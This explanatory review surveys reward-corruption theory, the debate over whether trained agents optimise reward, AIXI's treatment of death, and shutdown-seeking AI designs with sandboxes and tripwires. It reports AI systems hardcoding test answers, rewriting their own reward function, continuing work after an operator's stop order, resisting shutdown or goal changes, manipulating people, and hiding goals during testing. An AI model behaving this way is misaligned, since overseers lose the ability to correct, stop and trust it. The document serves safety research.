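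The second result concerns an agent that, like the VRL agent, uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Everitt and colleagues made its task easy by assuming that few states are corrupt, many are good, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, with 100 potentially corrupt states and rewards between 0 and 1, its worst-case loss is 0.99 per step in the long run, nearly the maximum possible. The agent settles on the state whose observed reward looks best, which may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

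The 2017 paper doesn't mention VRL, but its result suggests that VRL's safety depends heavily on the assumption that tampering is deliberate. The agent in that paper at least allows for the possibility that a reward is corrupt, whereas the VRL agent believes whatever it observes. The CP test can block tampering that the VRL agent foresees, but not a fault that it doesn't expect under either of its beliefs.

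Everitt and colleagues recommend giving the agent information that it can cross-check. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so it can't detect a corrupt state that shows a falsely high reward. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can learn about a given state from more than 2q others, a majority vote always gives the right answer, so three sources are enough when one state is corrupt. Stories that convey human values could provide this kind of information, as could a supervisor who evaluates situations while the agent is safely in the lab. Watching what a human does in the current situation is a borderline case, since it may reveal little about other states.

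When cross-checking is impossible, the agent can choose at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. This method, called quantilisation, works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good tiles, each worth 0.9, the standard Q-learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.01, while quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilising agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

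Everitt and Hutter (2018) applied the CP idea to agents that act over many steps in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, where they called it "corruption detection". The agent has a separate reward predictor, which learns from data that humans provide. It may adopt a policy only if the predictor's current belief in each possible reward function equals the belief the agent expects the predictor to have later under that policy. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt the data, meaning that it doesn't value a policy more highly merely because the policy misleads the predictor. It might still corrupt the data by accident, and the corrupted data might then lead it to corrupt more.

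They also found that the test may reject every policy. If the agent can perfectly predict what the predictor will learn, it expects the predictor's beliefs to change whatever action it takes. An agent could therefore be unable to act if it is clever enough to work out what its designers want before they tell it. As a partial fix, Everitt and Hutter cite then-unpublished work by Armstrong, Pedro Ortega and Jan Leike, which compares the expected belief with what the predictor would learn under some default policy.

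Another option is to make the agent and the predictor a single Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner passes the test automatically, because a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction, but the computation is often intractable. The paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues, which introduced current-reward-function optimisation, has superseded the 2018 report. It treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems, each with its own design principles.

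### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

The wireheading paper by Everitt and Hutter has 23 citations in Scopus, about twice as many as the prize-winning paper. In an online discussion, the alignment researcher Alex Turner guessed that nearly all its key claims are wrong, because it assumes that a trained agent wants reward.

The argument comes from an essay by Turner (2022), *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, the learning algorithm uses reward as a signal to change the agent's network, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. An agent that earns reward for eating pizza may come to want pizza rather than reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose to get the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. The definition of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent.

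A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network towards actions that earned more reward, without an explicit model of the world. Everitt and Hutter's agents do have such a model, and the ordinary reward maximiser in their paper pursues reward by definition. The objection therefore doesn't affect their theorem, but it does challenge their claim that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner will realise that it can rig its sensors, at least for agents trained by the methods Turner has in mind. How typical those methods are is disputed. According to the online question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward.

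The best reply came from Abram Demski, whose post on wireheading had prompted the discussion. Demski agreed that reinforcement learners don't, by definition, seize control of their reward, but argued that training can't discourage them from doing so. An agent that accurately models where its reward comes from will predict that reward at least as well as an equally capable agent that cares about the task, so feedback never favours the agent that cares about the task. Turner answered that the order of learning matters, since an agent that values the task before it learns about reward may keep that value. Turner has since conceded that this argument is weaker for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

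Language models often exploit flaws in their tasks, for instance by hardcoding the answers to the tests that check their code. Turner calls this specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to do well, and doesn't count it as evidence that models want reward for its own sake. In a 2024 experiment on reward tampering, Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's view of the models of that time, but a low rate in one experiment is weak evidence about more capable models.

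VRL does not protect against specification gaming, because it assumes that the principal's inner reward is always right. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It earned about 20% more points than a winning strategy but lost every race. Its sensors worked correctly, but the scoring was faulty. A VRL agent would have treated those points as reliable evidence that its designers wanted it to circle the lagoon.

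## What counts as death for AIXI, and will it avoid it?

Martin and colleagues define AIXI's death as the point when its environment stops returning percepts. The agents they study assign death a value of exactly zero, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk.

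### Where the missing probability comes from

AIXI can't exclude every program that stops producing percepts, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no procedure can even approximate a belief that excludes all such programs, however often it revises its answer.

Rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 is easier, but a computer's estimate of the belief may then fall as well as rise. Without rescaling, the computer can approximate the belief by running the programs in parallel and adding a program's weight whenever it outputs the sequence of percepts in question, so the estimate only rises.

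The semimeasure loss of an environment ν, after history h and action a, is the probability that goes missing at that step:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over all possible next percepts e. If there are two, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret the loss of the true environment μ as the real chance that the agent dies at that step. The loss of AIXI's belief ξ is the agent's estimate of that chance. The definition covers any pattern of death risks, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

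### Why death is worth zero

Death could also be a state that the agent never leaves, in which it receives the same percept forever. To compare the two definitions, Martin and colleagues add a "death percept" with reward 0 to the environment. Its probability at each step equals the semimeasure loss, so the probabilities now add up to 1. Once it appears, it repeats forever. They prove (Theorem 5) that every policy has the same value in both environments, since the death percept adds only zeros to the sum of rewards.

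An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, without its designers having to specify that reward or define death.

The result depends on the value function. An older definition of AIXI adds up the rewards to some distant step, counts only the histories that last that long, and then moves the step further and further away. In Leike and Hutter's words, this "conditions on surviving forever". Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a tiny reward at every step forever. Suppose the tiny reward is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9. The value function that Martin and colleagues use gives 1 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. The older function gives 0 for the first, because it ignores all rewards in histories that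 end, even those received before death, so the agent prefers the second.

### How the reward scale changes the choice

Theorems 7 and 8 follow almost immediately from the fact that an action leading to certain, immediate death has value 0. They concern an agent that knows the true environment and has at least one action whose value isn't 0. Suppose a lethal action is available. If rewards are non-negative, some other action is worth more, so the agent avoids the lethal one. If all rewards are negative, every action that doesn't lead to certain, immediate death is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a lethal one.

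This is unusual because adding the same number to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged. Leike and Hutter note that this holds if the environment's probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting d from every reward lowers a policy's value by d times the agent's expected discounted lifetime under that policy. That lifetime is the same for all policies if nothing can end the interaction, but if the agent can die, policies that keep it alive longer lose more value.

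*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The perilous action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the run ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights sum to 1.

Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. An agent that always chooses the perilous action has a chance of 2^(−t) of still being alive to collect its reward at step t, so its value is

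2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The agent chooses the safe action. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the reward for the safe action to −2 and the reward for the perilous one to −1. Always taking the safe action then has a value of −2, while always taking the perilous one has a value of −1/3, so the agent chooses the perilous action.

Subtracting anything more than 1/2 changes the agent's choice. With 0.8 subtracted, the rewards are 0.2 and 1.2, and the two policies are worth 0.2 and 0.4. Every reward is still positive, but the best policy runs a 50% risk of death at every step, so keeping rewards above zero isn't enough to make an agent cautious. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, which covers only certain death.

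### What AIXI learns from surviving

AIXI doesn't know its environment in advance. If the environment is safe, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death tends to zero, as one would hope. Martin and colleagues found that something similar happens in a dangerous environment.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares the risky environment μ with a safe twin, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose μ carries a 10% risk of death at some step and the agent survives it. The twin gave the observed percept a higher probability than μ did, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of μ against its twin by 0.9. After 20 such steps, the odds are 0.9^20, or about 0.12, times their starting value. According to Theorem 10, the odds never rise on any history, because only the agent's death would count in favour of μ,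 and the agent can't update its beliefs after dying.

The agent may still need a long time to change its mind. If the safe twin takes 10 more bits to describe, μ starts with 1,024 times its weight. Survival multiplies the odds of μ over the safe twin by the probability of surviving that long in μ, so the weights become equal only when that probability has fallen to about one in a thousand, after about 66 steps. AIXI's reasoning is sound, because anyone who didn't know which of the two environments they were in should update just as strongly on finding themselves alive. But if the environment is risky, the agents that have survived the most danger will be the most overconfident about their safety.

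Theorem 11 goes further. For any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death tends to zero "with μ-probability 1", provided that μ and its twin are computable. It is unclear what this means in an environment that usually kills the agent, because only an agent that lives forever has beliefs that can tend to a limit. At a risk of 10% per step, the chance of reaching step 100 is about one in 38,000, and the chance of living forever is zero.

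Wyeth and Hutter later proved that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the missing probability belongs to histories that stop. With a constant 10% risk of death, the finite histories have all the probability. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013) describes how to reduce a semimeasure to the largest ordinary measure that fits beneath it, which keeps only the probability of histories that never end. Here that measure is zero. Theorem 11 then holds only trivially, because the cases that obey it and the exceptions both have probability zero.

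If the agent instead has some chance of living forever, then on almost every history that never ends, the risks of death add up to a finite total and so shrink to zero. AIXI's estimate of the risk also shrinks to zero, so its confidence is justified in the long run.

The theorem is more informative if the percepts come from the safe twin. Martin and colleagues' proof limits the total expected squared difference between AIXI's predictions and the twin's to ln 2 times the twin's Kolmogorov complexity. An agent that somehow kept surviving would therefore come to predict as if it were safe. Theorem 10 avoids the difficulty because it applies to every finite history.

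Both theorems concern only the actions the agent actually takes. In Martin and colleagues' example, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is certain death. AIXI never jumps. Along the safe path, the risky environment and its twin make identical predictions, so their odds never change and AIXI goes on believing that the jump might kill it. It may become certain that it will live forever, but it would have to take risks and survive them to become sure that it is immortal.

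### Building an agent that wants to be switched off

Many goals give an agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't pursue them afterwards. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven current models it tested sometimes kept working after an operator told them to stop. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest reversing the incentive to stay on by making every reward negative. An agent too weak to end its own existence could still reduce its penalties by doing its task, but one that became capable enough would destroy itself instead of improving itself towards superintelligence.

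This would act as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI when it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires require designers to specify a condition the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. A death-seeking agent would set off the tripwire willingly. Martin and colleagues concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

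The theorems barely cover the most worrying stage, when an agent can't yet destroy itself but can make plans to do so, and those plans might harm people. Theorem 8 applies only when an action certain to kill the agent is immediately available.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops a similar idea in much more detail. It proposes giving an AI the sole final goal of being shut down, and putting it in an environment where that is difficult. For example, its designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe secured by cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If the AI can't crack the codes, it has to do the tasks, but if it learns to crack them, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

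Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. It could be defined, for instance, as computer use falling below some threshold. They also expect an AI with the goal of shutting down to be less likely to check endlessly whether it has succeeded. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips could keep using resources to make sure it had really made them, but an AI that has shut down can't check anything.

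They credit the 2016 paper for only part of this. An AI trained to press a shutdown button might come to care about the button instead of the shutdown, and disable the mechanism so that it could keep pressing the button. As a possible remedy, they cite Martin and colleagues' idea of making rewards systematically negative. Their section on tripwires doesn't cite the paper, although the paper had proposed the same kind of tripwire.

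### Would such an agent be safe, and would it be useful?

The 2015 paper on corrigibility objected that an agent that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can shut the agent down, learn from the episode and try again with a better environment. For example, if an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing images instead, its designers could punish it with a slow shutdown that leaves it not quite switched off. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to get shut down than doing the work. This reply is reasonable for disturbing pictures but much weaker for an agent that could do serious damage before anyone reacted, because the worse the damage, the sooner people would want to switch it off.

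Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge several other dangers:

- An AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population.
- An AI that regards its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of them are gone.
- An AI might behave well during testing to conceal a different goal, or its goal might change later.

They also accept that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, much like the realistic agent in the self-modification paper.

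Flawed training could also have the opposite effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that learns to value steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. If the goal is shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep collecting rewards for approaching shutdown.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) credits both earlier papers and tries to state what a proof of safety would need. The design has two nested sandboxes with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI break out and reach the button. A second goal, being helpful, applies only if the AI fails to shut down.

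Conitzer's informal theorem is that developers using this design will never create a dangerous AI, given four assumptions. These are that every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox, that developers test an AI at that intermediate level before building a stronger one, that this AI presses the button immediately, and that the developers then stop. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which Conitzer calls "rather strong". The assumption that developers will stop may be the hardest to rely on, since developers whose product keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox.

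The philosopher Elliott Thornley counts shutdown-seeking as a failure. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The agents of Theorems 7 and 8 are examples of the two preferences, with zero reward as the dividing line. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley judges that shutdown-seeking agents are "unlikely to be of much use", but refers readers to Martin and colleagues and to Goldstein and Robinson for the opposing view.

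Goldstein and Robinson answer that the environment, not the goal, makes the agent useful. That is possible, but designers would have to keep shutdown harder to achieve than the work, even as the agent improves. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and then deploying AIs with other goals, which would remove the tripwire at deployment.

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this also makes agents less useful. In a simple grid world where pressing a button prolongs the game, an ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while Thornley's agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent never encourage its own shutdown, because doing so might be desirable if the agent would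 otherwise cause a catastrophe.

### Death or ignorance?

All the results about AIXI's attitude to death assume that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter (Hutter also co-wrote the 2016 paper) write that they know of no strong arguments that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. Probability goes missing because some programs stop making predictions, which may be a defect of those programs rather than a sign that the agent is in danger. Conversely, a program that models a robot's destruction might keep producing blank percepts forever, so no probability would be missing.

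Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to interpret the loss as total ignorance. If a belief gives probability 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to another, the remaining 0.1 could belong to either or be split between them. The belief then stands for a set of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing part. To choose actions given such a set, Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule that values each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for it. The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral.

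If the lowest possible reward is 0, nothing changes in the agent's behaviour. The worst that can happen after the predictions stop is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth exactly as much as death. With any other lowest reward, the two interpretations come apart, as the example with the safe and perilous actions shows:

| Meaning of the missing probability | Rewards | Always safe | Always perilous | Better policy |
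|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | Perilous |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Perilous |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 | Perilous |

The pessimistic agent assumes it will receive the lowest reward, 1, at every step after the predictions stop. This adds 2/3 to the value of the perilous policy. Because every distribution in the set adds up to 1, subtracting 3 from the rewards now lowers the value of both policies by 3 and doesn't change their ranking.

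Theorem 8 therefore fails for this agent, and so does the tripwire based on it. However negative the rewards are, the agent expects to receive the lowest one forever after a complete loss of predictions. No policy can do worse, so the agent never prefers such a loss to another outcome. Theorems 10 and 11 still hold mathematically, but they now describe an agent that grows confident that its predictions won't run out, which may have nothing to do with safety.

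The pessimistic agent may also choose badly if the run ends. With rewards of 1 and 2, it takes the perilous action because it expects 4/3, but it collects 2/3 on average, less than it would have earned from the safe action. A designer who knows that the agent can be destroyed has a reason to include death explicitly, with a chosen reward, rather than rely on the missing probability to represent it.

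The pessimistic value function does have a technical advantage. If the utility function is continuous and a computer can approximate it from below, the same holds for the value of the best policy. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether a principled way of rescaling the probabilities would be better.
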